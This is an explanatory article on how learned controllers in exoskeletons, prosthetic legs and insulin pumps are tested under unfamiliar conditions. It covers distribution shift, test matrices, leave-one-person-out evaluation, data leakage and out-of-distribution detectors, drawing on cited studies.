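# Testing AI controllers for assistive and medical devices under unfamiliar conditions

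## Learned controllers and unfamiliar conditions

Powered exoskeletons, prosthetic legs, insulin pumps, feeding robots and brain-computer interfaces all contain a controller, a program that turns sensor readings into actions such as a push at the ankle or a dose of insulin. Engineers have traditionally written these programs as explicit rules and tuned them by hand for each user. *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026) reports that tuning such a prosthesis can take up to five hours per person. Developers increasingly fit the program to recorded data instead, or train it by trial and error. The result is a learned controller, which roboticists also call a policy.

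A learned controller produces an output for any sensor reading, even one unlike anything in its training data. Outside the laboratory, a device encounters new bodies, movements and surroundings, and it still acts on the controller's output. Developers therefore need to test before release how the controller behaves in conditions its training data did not cover.

### One control cycle of an ankle exoskeleton

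One example is the ankle exoskeleton tested outdoors in *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues, 2025). It consists of two motorised boots, each with an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, and an encoder, which senses the angle of the ankle.

A small onboard computer receives the readings 175 times a second. A neural network estimates the gait phase from a window of the latest 175 samples, about one second of movement. The gait phase is how far the leg has progressed through the current stride, from 0% at one heel strike to 100% at the next. A smooth curve, whose shape depends on the estimated speed and slope, then converts the phase into a torque. The computer sends the torque command to the boots and the motors pull. This slightly changes how the leg moves, which changes the next readings. The full cycle runs 105 times a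 second.

The device operates in a closed loop because its actions change the readings it receives next. An insulin controller does the same, but more slowly. It chooses a dose based on a glucose reading, and the dose affects later readings.

Other designs use the learned component at a different stage of control. *Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation* (Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues, 2024) describes a hip and knee exoskeleton whose network estimates the torque the wearer's body is producing at each joint. After a short delay, the motors add 20% of the estimated torque at the hip and 15% at the knee. In the prosthesis of Shim and colleagues, the network outputs the motor torque directly while the foot is on the ground.

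The network in the ankle exoskeleton was trained on recordings of nine people wearing the boots on a treadmill. They walked at various speeds and jogged at different inclines, with the motors sometimes on and sometimes off. Force sensors in the treadmill supplied the true gait phase. The training distribution is the range of conditions in those recordings and how often each occurs. It includes no stairs, chairs, jumps or patients. A reading is out of distribution (OOD) if it falls outside that range, or is so rare within it that the controller learned little about it.

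Researchers partly choose which conditions count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Tourk and colleagues counted stairs as OOD even though the recordings included ramps. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that the term has no generally agreed, precise definition. It distinguishes whether two datasets differ from whether a model is within its domain of competence, the region where its individual predictions can be trusted. The answers can differ, since a controller can fail on a rare condition that was in its data and do well on one that wasn't.

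### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a controller is trained and those in which it is used. To distinguish the kinds of shift, let *x* be a window of readings and *y* the correct response. Then *p(x)* describes how often each window occurs, and *p(y|x)* describes which response is correct for a given window.

**The inputs change.** In covariate shift, *p(x)* differs between training and use while *p(y|x)* stays the same. A wearer of the ankle exoskeleton might climb a ramp steeper than any treadmill incline used in training. The rule linking movement to useful torque still holds, but the network has to apply it to readings it has no examples of. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a diagnostic model that is trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the diagnostic logic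 unchanged.

**The correct response changes.** In concept shift, *p(y|x)* changes, so the same reading calls for a different action. In *Towards Data-Driven Adaptive Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-stroke Gait*, Weigend, Choe and colleagues (2025) tested an ankle exoskeleton that estimates the torque at the user's ankle and supplies a fixed proportion of it. That rule suits a healthy walker, but a weak ankle produces little torque, so the device gives little help to someone who needs a lot. Weigend and colleagues concede that this direct scaling is not optimal for people with ankle weakness. In the medical example from Guan and colleagues, a new clinical guideline means that the same patient features should lead to a different label.

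**The body or device responds differently.** This kind of shift is a change in *p(s′|s,a)*, the probability that action *a* in physical state *s* of the body and device leads to state *s′*. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it transition-dynamics shift. A worn exoskeleton motor that delivers less torque for the same command is one example. Sinha and colleagues describe the same fault in a delivery drone, whose slowly degrading actuators make a learned model of its motion dangerously inaccurate. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) simulated patients who differ in how strongly they respond to insulin and how fast they absorb it. Equal doses at equal glucose levels therefore had different effects, and the controller could not observe the cause.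 Controllers that met safety limits on their training patients often broke them on new virtual patients.

In real cases, the inputs and the correct responses often change together. If a motion sensor slips around the shin, for example, the leg moves as before but the readings differ, and a familiar reading now corresponds to a different leg position. The 2026 taxonomy classifies this separately as a shift in *p(o|s)*, the way a state *s* produces an observation *o*. Weigend and colleagues met this problem in practice and had to mathematically rotate their recordings from healthy walkers, because the sensors sat differently on the stroke survivors.

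The kind of change determines which test can reveal a problem. A program that checks whether readings look familiar can detect changed inputs, but it cannot detect a change in the correct response when the readings still look ordinary. Altered dynamics may become visible only after the device has acted, in the sequence of readings.

### How a closed loop creates its own shift

All these shifts come from outside the controller, but a closed loop can also produce a shift by itself. If the ankle exoskeleton pushes slightly too early, the leg swings slightly differently, and the next window contains a movement that the training recordings may lack. The estimate from that window is likely to be worse, and so is the next push.

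*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the expected number of mistakes by a controller that imitates an expert. Suppose the controller errs with probability *ε* at each step in the situations the expert encounters. If errors had no after-effects, the expected number of mistakes over *T* steps would be *Tε*. But one error can lead to situations absent from the expert's recordings, where the controller may be wrong at every remaining step. The first error can happen at any of *T* steps, with probability at most *ε* each time, and can lead to mistakes on up to *T* steps, so the bound is *T*²*ε*. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, roughly one second of exoskeleton control, the expected number of mistakes could be 10 instead of 0.1.

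This is the worst case, though Ross and colleagues point to problems where it occurs. Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), is to run the learned controller, record the situations it gets into, and have the expert supply the correct action for each. These examples are added to the training data, and the controller is retrained. With DAgger, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to *T* if the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps.

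That argument treats each action as right or wrong, whereas a torque is usually a little off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small deviations can grow even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves. In some stable systems, any smooth, deterministic controller that learns only from expert recordings ends up with an error that exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses pairs of systems that the recordings are too sparse to distinguish, so that a controller copying the expert destabilises one of them. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states limit the growth, and in the paper's simulations, committing to several actions at a time did too.

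Shim and colleagues measured the effect on a real prosthesis. They first fed their network the sensor logs from a session in which an older, rule-based controller was driving the leg, so the network's output had no influence on its input. They then let the network drive the leg. Agreement with the older controller, expressed as R² (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average), fell from 0.97 to 0.68 for ankle angle and from 0.99 to 0.80 for ankle torque. The typical error in angle rose from about 1 degree to about 3.

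At the knee, by contrast, agreement for the angle barely fell (0.99 and then 0.98), while agreement for torque was poor in both conditions. Shim and colleagues attribute the poor torque result to inconsistent training examples, not to feedback. The figures measure resemblance to an older controller, not how well anyone walked, and they come from a study with four participants. Even so, an ankle controller that was almost perfect on recordings drifted once it controlled the device. Accuracy on recorded data is necessary for this sort of device, but it cannot replace a test with the motors on.

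### Noticing, withstanding and adapting

A claim that a controller "handles" unfamiliar conditions may mean that the system detects them, that the controller keeps working in them without changing, or that the controller uses new data to adapt to the new user or setting. These abilities need separate tests because a device can have one without the others.

The hip and knee exoskeleton of Molinaro and colleagues can handle many unfamiliar activities, but it does not detect when an activity is unfamiliar. They withheld nine of 28 activities from training, and the network still estimated joint torques with an average R² of 0.83 at the hip and 0.85 at the knee. Three users then tried eight further tasks chosen to be unlike the training data, including burpees and a mimed basketball layup. Hip R² on these tasks ranged from 0.24 to 0.92. The controller scales, delays and filters each estimate before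 it reaches the motor, but does not check whether the estimate is good. *IMU-based Real-Time Crutch Gait Phase and Step Detections in Lower-Limb Exoskeletons* (Shakkour, Hexner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network trained only on healthy people also worked for a paralysed user. That is encouraging, but it does not show whether the system would flag a user for whom it did not work.

A device can also detect unfamiliar conditions without controlling any better in them. Tourk and colleagues gave their ankle exoskeleton an OOD detector that switches assistance off during unfamiliar movements, but the underlying controller is no better on stairs than it was before. They also note that "novelty and danger are correlated but not identical", since the controller may assist acceptably in some new movements and poorly in some familiar ones.

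A controller that keeps learning during use can lose accuracy on conditions it handled earlier. Song and Kang (2026), in *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Gait Feature-Aware Experience Replay*, built a hip exoskeleton that updates its gait-phase network at every third heel strike, whether or not anything unusual has happened. They tested it on able-bodied people imitating the one-sided gait that often follows a stroke. When the network updated without replaying stored data from earlier conditions, it adapted to the current speed and slope but lost accuracy on the previous ones, a loss that a test of only the current task would have missed.

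### Why errors are costly

A clinician can reject a poor suggestion from a diagnostic program, but someone using an assistive or medical device may be unable to override a bad command. The ankle exoskeleton issues a new command about every hundredth of a second, too fast for its wearer to veto, and a person with a weak or paralysed leg may not have the strength to resist the motor. Someone asleep cannot correct an insulin pump. The exoskeleton that Weigend and colleagues used has an emergency stop, but they also smoothed the torque estimate, applied only about a fifth of it, and had their participant wear a harness attached to the ceiling.

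People with a lower-limb amputation take 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day, so even a program that recognises the type of movement correctly 99% of the time makes 30 to 40 errors a day, Shim and colleagues estimate. Each error can unbalance the user.

Switching the device off does not remove the risk. A push at the ankle while the foot is in the air can trip the wearer, but Tourk and colleagues caution that disengaging the assistance is also unsafe for some people, particularly those who depend on it. A prosthetic knee that gives way under load can cause a fall, and Shim and colleagues added a resisting torque to theirs to stop it from buckling. Similarly, too much insulin drives glucose below about 70 mg/dL, the more acute danger, and too little lets it rise above 180 mg/dL.

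The people most exposed to these errors are often the hardest to collect data from. Stroke survivors tire quickly, and their gaits differ widely. Weigend and colleagues gathered 12,710 strides from six unimpaired people but only 1,334 from four stroke survivors. The stroke survivors' comfortable walking speeds ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. Developers cannot make up the shortfall by retraining a controller through trial and error on patients, because ethical constraints rule this out in medical control, as Kwon and colleagues note.

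## Testing on users and tasks left out of training

A developer who can recruit only a few patients has to decide which conditions to test with them and whose data to keep out of training. Both decisions depend on the device's operating conditions, meaning the stated set of users, tasks, surroundings and device states for which it must work.

### From intended use to a test matrix

Developers of automated vehicles call such a statement an operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes it as the boundary within which the system must work properly. Test cases should cover every essential scenario inside it, although nobody can list every situation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes the same practice for AI systems in general, because a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may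 not be safe on city roads. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration expects test data to represent the intended users and environments. The data should generally come from different sites than the training data, according to guidance wording from December 2024 that the law firm King & Spalding reproduces.

Suppose a developer wants to release an ankle exoskeleton for stroke survivors who walk indoors and on pavements. "Indoors and on pavements" is too vague to test, but the developer can identify testable variables by asking how the device could physically fail and which conditions would make that failure more likely.

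| Failure | Physical cause | Condition to vary | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motor pushes while the foot is in the air | The gait-phase estimate lags behind a change of pace | Walking speed | No push above 1 Nm during swing |
| The push comes too early or too late | The ankle moves differently on hills and soft ground | Slope, surface | Push starts within 5% of a stride of the correct moment |
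| The controller misreads the leg's position | A motion sensor slips around the shin | Sensor position | Same timing limit |
| The push is weaker than commanded | The motor is worn | Motor condition | Delivered torque within 10% of the command |
| The wearer loses balance | Leaning on a cane changes how the leg carries weight | Cane or no cane | No stumble |

The limits in the last column are examples. A developer would agree on the actual limits with clinicians before the first trial and apply them separately to every combination of conditions in the matrix, because an average over all combinations would let good results on level ground offset stumbles on a slope.

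The number of cells grows quickly with each added variable. Four speeds, five slopes, three surfaces, three sensor positions, two motor conditions and two cane conditions make 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 720 cells. Testing each cell for one minute would take 12 hours of walking per person, and adding one more variable with three levels would raise that to 36 hours. The 720 cells don't include ankle weakness, because a developer can vary it only by recruiting people who have it.

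Software testers shorten such lists with a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of levels for any two variables (or any three, or more) at least once. In an example from *FairSense* (2025), ten variables with two levels each have 1,024 combinations, but 12 tests cover every pair. The exoskeleton matrix would need at least 20 tests, because each of the four speeds has to be tested with each of the five slopes.

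Testing only small combinations of conditions relies on an assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures occur when just a few conditions coincide. Part of the evidence comes from medical devices. *Our Research Program*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that failures in medical device software involved one to four interacting variables, and that later studies of thousands of failure reports found no more than six. However, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) note that only 109 of the 342 device recalls behind the medical finding had enough detail to count the variables. Those devices also ran conventional programs, so the finding may not apply to neural networks.

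A matrix can also leave out a condition that matters. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that people list conditions they find difficult, such as fog, but a network processes arrays of numbers and may fail under other conditions. Their example is an image-recognition network that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They propose probing the trained network to find out where it works, but they are unsure how feasible that is.

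### A vehicle controller tested outside its training conditions

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) applies the whole procedure to a simulated car. The controller performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180° and drives on forwards. Its developers had refined it on dry asphalt from a single starting state, and under those conditions it succeeded 90.11% of the time.

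For each physical limit, such as tyre grip, the researchers worked out how the manoeuvre could exceed it, which measurement would show this, which control decision would cause it and which condition would make that decision more likely. They used this analysis to choose four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds and three headings at which the controller changes phase. They also varied whether it was day or night and used three lengths of recording after the manoeuvre. These two variables should make no difference, so they served as a check on the test itself. The full grid has 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 trials.

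A trial passed if the car turned to within 10° of 180° and had stopped spinning and sliding when the controller handed back control. The training objective had scored the final heading but not whether the car had stopped spinning and sliding. The car completed the turn in only 215 trials (18.7%) and met both criteria in 195 (16.9%). Results were almost the same by day and by night, as expected.

The 16.9% is a share of grid cells, not a success rate on real roads, and two features of the grid lower it. Two of the grid's variables, reverse speed and heading, are the controller's own switching thresholds, so many trials tested a deliberately mistuned controller. Every trial that began half a second after the simulator placed the car also failed, most likely because the car was still settling on its suspension. Without those starts, the best of the twelve threshold settings passed 54 of 72 trials,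 or 75%, which is much higher than 16.9% but still well below 90%.

The grid exposed an interaction that testing one variable at a time would have missed. Switching at a later heading helped at a reverse speed of 10 metres per second but prevented completion at 6. Results also depended on the pass criterion. The simulation software's built-in score was looser and counted rotation after the handover. By that score, one threshold setting did best, with 54.2% success, but no trial at that setting passed the stricter criterion.

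Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried an adaptive search, which tests the extreme combinations first and then narrows in on the boundary between passing and failing. It found 181 of the 195 passing trials with 631 tests instead of 1,152, but missed two small, isolated regions where the controller worked. Such a search could also miss a small region of failure inside a range that looks safe.

### Leaving out people and tasks

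A controller's test results depend on whose data it was trained on, as well as on the conditions in the test matrix. In leave-one-person-out testing, the developer trains the controller on data from everyone except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each person. The scores estimate how well the training method works for a new person from the same population.

Shim and colleagues tested their network on people left out of training, using recordings of 18 people with above-knee amputations. Depending on the terrain, R² for the torque estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.58 at the knee and from 0.37 to 0.59 at the ankle. These values are far below the 0.99 the network reached for ankle torque when compared with one fixed controller on level ground. One likely reason is that experimenters had tuned the prosthesis separately for each person, and a network cannot infer a new person's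 settings from sensor readings alone.

Leave-one-task-out testing similarly excludes an activity from training and then tests on it. Scherpereel (2024), in *Enabling Scalable, Versatile, and Robust Control for Robotic Exoskeletons*, used recordings of 12 people moving without an exoskeleton. He removed all versions of a task together, such as walking at all three speeds, because a network trained on slow and fast walking can easily estimate torque at the speed between. With only joint-angle and motion sensors, R² for torque on the excluded task averaged 0.56 at the hip and 0.62 at the knee. Adding muscle-activity sensors and simulated pressure insoles raised these averages to 0.76 and 0.86.

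Each of those networks had trained on other tasks by the same person, so the scores apply to a familiar user doing a new task. To claim that a device works for new users doing new tasks, a developer has to leave both out of training at once. Claims about new hardware likewise require testing on devices left out of training. *A Unified Kinematic Representation Enables Reusable Biological Joint Moment Estimation* (2026) reports torque estimates on exoskeletons that had supplied no training data.

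### How test data leak into training

A held-out test gives too high a score if information about the test data reaches the training process, a problem called leakage. This can easily happen by accident when sensor data is divided into overlapping windows. If a window contains *L* samples and the next one starts *s* samples later, the two share a fraction (*L* − *s*)/*L* of their data. The ankle exoskeleton described earlier uses windows of 175 samples, so windows that start one sample apart share 99.4% of their data. A developer who shuffles all the windows and sets some aside at random will therefore test the network on near-copies of its training data.

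*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) reports that, under random splits, spacing the windows 100 samples apart instead of 2 lowered macro precision (the share of the model's predictions for each class that are correct, averaged over classes) by a median of 0.256. Part of that drop may come from having fewer windows to train on. Splitting by person or by device prevents overlapping windows from being divided between the training and test data, since no window contains data from two people.

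Leakage can also happen before the data are split into training and test sets. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns against scaling all readings with an average that includes the test people, and against choosing input variables by how well they predict the answer across the whole dataset. It also describes models that recognise the recording device or the clinic and use it to predict the answer. Shuffling the correct answers at random and repeating the whole procedure can reveal a leak from variable selection. If the score is still better than chance, test answers have influenced training.

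In an audit of models for Parkinson's disease, *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) found that choosing variables using the full dataset, including the test data, inflated one model's score from 0.71 to nearly perfect. When no person appeared in both the training and test data, a voice-based model still had an AUROC of about 0.69 to 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, and guessing gives 0.5. The paper recommends treating any accuracy from a split by recording, rather than by person, as an upper bound.

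### Why the person is the unit of evidence

Even with a clean split, a test on ten people can produce a million windows that mostly repeat the same evidence, because a controller that makes errors on one person's gait tends to make them in many of that person's windows. A confidence interval calculated as if these were a million separate tests will therefore be too narrow.

In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) simulated comparisons between two equally accurate classifiers, so any significant difference was a false alarm. A sound test should produce one about 5% of the time. For claims about new people, treating windows as independent gave false alarms in 72.4% of comparisons. Correcting for the similarity of neighbouring windows lowered the rate only to 66.2%, because the correction ignored differences between people. Using one average per person lowered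 it to 5.5%.

The corresponding 95% interval for *I* people is the mean of their individual scores plus or minus *t* × *s*/√*I*, where *s* is the standard deviation of those scores and *t* comes from Student's t distribution with *I* − 1 degrees of freedom. The value of *t* is 2.08 for 22 people and larger for smaller groups.

A good average can hide a user for whom the device works poorly, as an invented example shows. Ten people each take 2,000 strides in an exoskeleton, and the developer requires correct timing on at least 95% of strides. The timing is correct on 99% of strides for nine people and 60% for the tenth. The average is 95.1%, so the device appears to pass. A confidence interval that treats all 20,000 strides as independent runs only from 94.8% to 95.4%. One that treats each person as a single observation runs from 86% to 104%. The upper limit is impossible because a symmetrical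 interval is a poor fit for such lopsided results.

Neither interval shows that one wearer gets a badly timed push on two strides out of five. The developer should apply the criterion to each wearer and report the worst result alongside the average. Even if all ten wearers had passed, the true failure rate could be as high as one wearer in four.

When Shim and colleagues tested a prosthesis on four people, peak ankle torque changed with walking speed in the wrong direction for one of them. In the training data, peak torque rose by 0.96 Nm per kilogram of body mass for each extra metre per second. For that participant the slope was −0.47, so the ankle pushed less as the person walked faster, while the other three averaged 0.85. The average across all four was 0.52, which hides the reversal because it looks like a weaker version of the right behaviour. With so few people and such different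 responses, the 95% interval for this average ran from −0.29 to 1.33, despite the many strides recorded.

That participant was the only one new to the device. The network estimated speed mainly from a force sensor in the leg, and this person loaded the leg in an unusual way. A test matrix of speeds and slopes would not have included experience with the device.

Averages over activities can mislead in the same way, because common activities dominate them. On one of their real datasets, Shi and colleagues could not distinguish two activity classifiers by overall accuracy, but one scored 13 to 18 percentage points higher when every activity had equal weight. For an assistive device, the rare activities that count for little in overall accuracy may include using stairs.

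### An exoskeleton tested in 28 activities

Molinaro and colleagues ran an early test of a learned controller on new people and new tasks, using a hip and knee exoskeleton with its motors running. To provide training data, ten people first performed 28 activities in 66 variants with the motors off, then performed 46 of those variants with hand-designed assistance. Five more people performed the activities while a preliminary network controlled the motors, so the training data included movements influenced by a learned controller.

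Ten people then tested the final version. Three had taken part earlier, so for each of them the researchers trained a separate network from scratch without that person's data. Motion-capture cameras and force plates supplied the true joint torques.

The average R² on the nine withheld activities was above 0.8 at both joints, but the researchers had chosen those activities with an algorithm rather than at random. Using earlier recordings made without the exoskeleton, the algorithm started with level walking and repeatedly added the activity that most improved the estimates for all the others. With 19 activities, the error was within 5% of the error from training on all 28, and the researchers withheld the remaining nine.

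These were the activities least needed for training the network, and several were closely related to activities it did train on. For example, it was tested on climbing stairs after training on descending them, and on walking downhill after training on walking uphill. The result shows that the network can handle activities that fall between familiar ones, but it probably overstates how well the network would do on an arbitrary new activity.

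Three users also performed eight extra tasks, which are a stricter test because the researchers had never tested or analysed them before. Across these tasks, R² ranged from 0.32 to above 0.9 for the knee and from 0.24 to above 0.9 for the hip. Tourk and colleagues later cited the 0.24 as the controller's accuracy on extremely dynamic tasks. The figure is correct, but it is the lowest of the eight hip results and comes from three people.

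R² compares the squared errors of the estimates with those of a constant guess at the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the true torque at each moment, *ŷ* is the estimate and *ȳ* is the average true torque. An R² of 0.24 means that the squared error is 76% of what it would be from always guessing *ȳ*. The typical error is then 87% of the torque's standard deviation, so the estimate is only slightly better than that constant guess.

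Scherpereel, who worked on the same exoskeleton, reports that burpees and mountain climbers (bringing the knees to the chest in a push-up position) gave the worst results, possibly because the hands carry part of the body's weight in both. The pressure insoles may also have been inaccurate while users were on their toes. The network's torque estimates were low in these tasks and did not impede the users. This failure is fairly harmless when a device only supplements a healthy person's effort, but someone who relies on the assistance to stand would lose it.

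The torque estimates failed differently on the mimed basketball layup. R² was in the normal range, but absolute error was much higher than for other tasks because the estimates followed the shape of the true torque at the wrong magnitude. Some versions of R² are unaffected by this kind of error. Elsewhere in his thesis, Scherpereel calculates R² from the best-fitting straight line between estimated and true torque, which gives a perfect score of 1 even if every estimate is exactly half the true value. A pass criterion for torque therefore needs a limit on absolute error as well as a minimum R².

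Accurate estimates did not always make the device useful. In level walking, assistance reduced the energy users needed by 14.3% compared with wearing the exoskeleton switched off. But they still used 8.0% more energy than without the exoskeleton, which Molinaro and colleagues attribute to its weight of about 7 kilograms. The test users were able-bodied and 22 years old on average, so leaving each of them out of training shows how the controller handles other young, healthy people but not stroke survivors.

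### Two different failures in a prosthetic leg

Shim and colleagues ran their prosthesis network on recorded data and in live use, which makes it possible to distinguish two causes of failure. The network's ankle output matched an older controller's almost perfectly on recordings but drifted from it in live use, while its knee torque differed from the older controller's in both.

The ankle result points to the feedback effect described earlier, in which a controller's small errors produce unfamiliar readings. The typical error in ankle torque rose from 0.047 to 0.112 Nm per kilogram of body mass. Tests on recordings made with the older controller could not have revealed this increase, however many people were left out of training. Shim and colleagues suggest DAgger or a related training method as a remedy.

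The knee result has a different cause, because the network's output already differed from the older controller's before the network controlled the device. Near the end of each step's contact with the ground, the network produced a knee-bending torque that the older controller did not. Experimenters had tuned the size and timing of that torque separately for each person in the training data. The network appears to have learned a compromise between those settings, while the older controller used only one of them. A developer can find this kind of fault with little effort by testing the network on recordings before anyone wears the device.

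The knee error on recordings was also small, despite an R² of 0.00. It was typically 0.049 Nm per kilogram, or about 3.4 Nm for a 70-kilogram person. The ankle error was about the same, with an R² of 0.99. The knee's R² was much lower because the older controller's knee torque barely varied, so even a small error was as large as that variation. Finding out whether the error matters to someone walking would take a direct measurement, such as counting stumbles or knee buckling, because the network might have bent the knee at a different moment from the older controller and still suited the user well.

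On uphill ramps, the network also bent the knee less before heel strike than in the training data. The shortfall was largest on shallow slopes, where the readings resemble those from level walking. Shim and colleagues attribute this partly to the large majority of level strides in the data, which biases the estimates towards level walking, and partly to inconsistent knee settings in the ramp recordings. More recordings of the same kind would not fix any of these faults, because correcting the ankle requires data from the network's own live use, correcting the knee requires consistent target behaviour, and correcting the ramp errors requires both consistent targets and a larger share of ramp strides in the training examples.

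## Detecting unfamiliar sensor readings

Tests on people and tasks left out of training cover only the conditions a developer thought to include. After release, a device is also used in conditions nobody tested, and it has to detect them from its own sensors. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that runs alongside the controller, scores how much each reading differs from the training data, and flags readings whose score passes a threshold. Tourk and colleagues built and trained one for their ankle exoskeleton, then used it outdoors.

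### From sensor window to flag

The detector starts with the controller's one-second window of sensor readings, which holds 2,800 numbers across 16 channels. For each leg, the channels are three accelerations, three rotation rates, the ankle angle and the ankle velocity.

The detector then turns the window into a single score. The method that worked best for Tourk and colleagues measures disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same job. Seven networks learn to estimate gait phase from the treadmill recordings. Training pushes them all towards the right answer on familiar windows, so they agree there, but nothing makes them agree on other windows. The score is the variance of their estimates, averaged over the two legs:

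Ψ(*x*) = ½ [Var(*l*₁, …, *l*₇) + Var(*r*₁, …, *r*₇)]

Here *l*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ are network *i*'s estimates of the sine of the gait phase for the left and right leg. Gait phase jumps from 100% to 0% at heel strike, so without the sine, estimates of 99% and 1% would look far apart although they describe almost the same moment.

This score needs recordings with a known gait phase, which a movement such as sitting down doesn't have. An autoencoder avoids the problem because it learns without labels. It compresses the window *x* into a short code *z* (28 numbers in this study) and then rebuilds the window from the code as *x̂*. The usual score is the reconstruction error:

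Ψ(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

The idea is that an autoencoder trained only on walking and jogging will rebuild other movements badly.

A density-based score instead asks whether the code *z* lies in a region that training data also occupy. One example is the local outlier factor:

LOF(*z*) = (1/*k*) Σ *ρ*(*z*ⱼ) / *ρ*(*z*)

The sum runs over the *k* training codes *z*ⱼ nearest to *z*, and *ρ* is the local density around a code, which is high when its own neighbours are close. A value near 1 means *z* is about as crowded as its neighbours. A value of 3 means the neighbours are in regions three times as dense as the region around *z*, so *z* is isolated.

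Single scores are noisy, so the detector smooths them over the latest 88 samples, about half a second, and raises a flag if the smoothed score is above a threshold. In the exoskeleton, a flag makes the motors release the ankle, although switching off is not safe for every user.

Tourk and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the scores on the training data, so 0.5% of training windows would exceed it. A developer can choose this threshold without examples of unfamiliar movement, which is an advantage because no collection of such examples could be complete.

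### Five detectors on recorded data

Three people, one of whom was also among the nine in the training recordings, provided validation data for comparing designs and adjusting settings. The offline test used recordings of three other people doing familiar walking and jogging and unfamiliar movements such as lunging, kicking, lying down and climbing stairs.

The table shows two measures from the offline test. The J-statistic is the share of unfamiliar windows the detector flags plus the share of familiar windows it passes, minus 1, so it is 0 for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. AUROC here is how often an unfamiliar window scores higher than a familiar one, and it does not depend on the detection threshold.

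| Detector | J-statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble estimating gait phase | 92.3% | 0.993 |
| One-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data | 85.1% | 0.982 |
| Ensemble estimating correlations between sensor channels | 70.9% | 0.988 |
| Network trained to tell real windows from artificial ones | 63.0% | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder with local outlier factor | 58.5% | 0.909 |

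The third detector ranked windows almost as well as the first, but its threshold was poorly set. With a threshold chosen afterwards from the test data, its J-statistic rose to 89.5%. Tourk and colleagues point out that a threshold set at a percentile of training scores can depend heavily on a few unusual movements in the training set.

The support vector machine's result depended on a setting that controls how closely the boundary follows the data. With the software's default value, AUROC on the validation data was 0.486, no better than guessing. A different value raised it to 0.988, but the researchers could find that value only because they had examples of unfamiliar movement.

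No threshold on reconstruction error separated familiar from unfamiliar windows at any code size. Many of the unfamiliar activities involved standing, sitting or exercising in place, and a window with little movement is close to a flat line in every channel. The autoencoder could rebuild a flat line easily without having trained on one, but it rebuilt walking by new people less accurately than the walking in its training data.

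The codes separated better, with walking and jogging forming a ring, as repetitive movements often do. With the local outlier factor applied to the codes, the autoencoder reached a J-statistic of 84.9% on the validation data but only 58.5% in the offline test. Tourk and colleagues report that the result did not generalise but give no specific cause. Selection is a likely cause, since they had tried many code sizes and kept a design that did well on the validation data, while the test included new people and new activities. Reporting only the validation result would have badly overstated the detector's performance.

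### The outdoor test

Three more people then wore the exoskeleton on a university campus while the gait-phase ensemble switched the motors on and off. They walked, jogged, used ramps and stairs, stepped on and off a kerb, sat on a bench, jumped, and picked up objects. Three outside observers watched the videos and labelled a moment as familiar if the person was walking or jogging for at least two steps, and as unfamiliar otherwise.

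AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.943 and the J-statistic from 92.3% to 74.4%. Tourk and colleagues caution that the two tests are not directly comparable because the outdoor course included different activities and transitions between activities.

The detector was least accurate on stairs, where it classified 71.1% of windows correctly, compared with more than 85% for every other group of activities. The steps on the course were shallow, 15 cm high and 41 cm deep, so climbing them resembled walking up a ramp, which the training data included. Accuracy was 88.9% on a separate, steeper staircase with steps 18 cm high and 28.5 cm deep. The seven networks' estimates diverge only when a movement differs from the training data in ways that affect those estimates, and movement on shallow stairs apparently differs too little.

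The detector was also slow. A median over half a second changes only after more than half of the scores in it have changed, which takes about a quarter of a second. The window adds to the delay because, just after a change of activity, it still contains mostly data from the old one. On average, the exoskeleton withdrew assistance 0.33 seconds after an unfamiliar movement began, and the belt that pulls on the ankle took another 0.12 seconds to go slack. In 5 of 11 such changes, the wearer received mistimed assistance, which lasted 0.29 seconds on average and peaked at about 17 Nm. Less smoothing would shorten the delay but let more isolated spikes switch the motors off.

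### Checking the reported figures

The paper's main result is an F1 score of 90.3% offline and 89.3% outdoors. Tourk and colleagues treat unfamiliar windows as the positive class, so F1 combines recall, the share of unfamiliar windows the detector identifies, with precision, the share of windows it labels unfamiliar that really are. They report that unfamiliar windows made up 80.1% of one test set, evidently the offline one, and 57.1% of the outdoor one.

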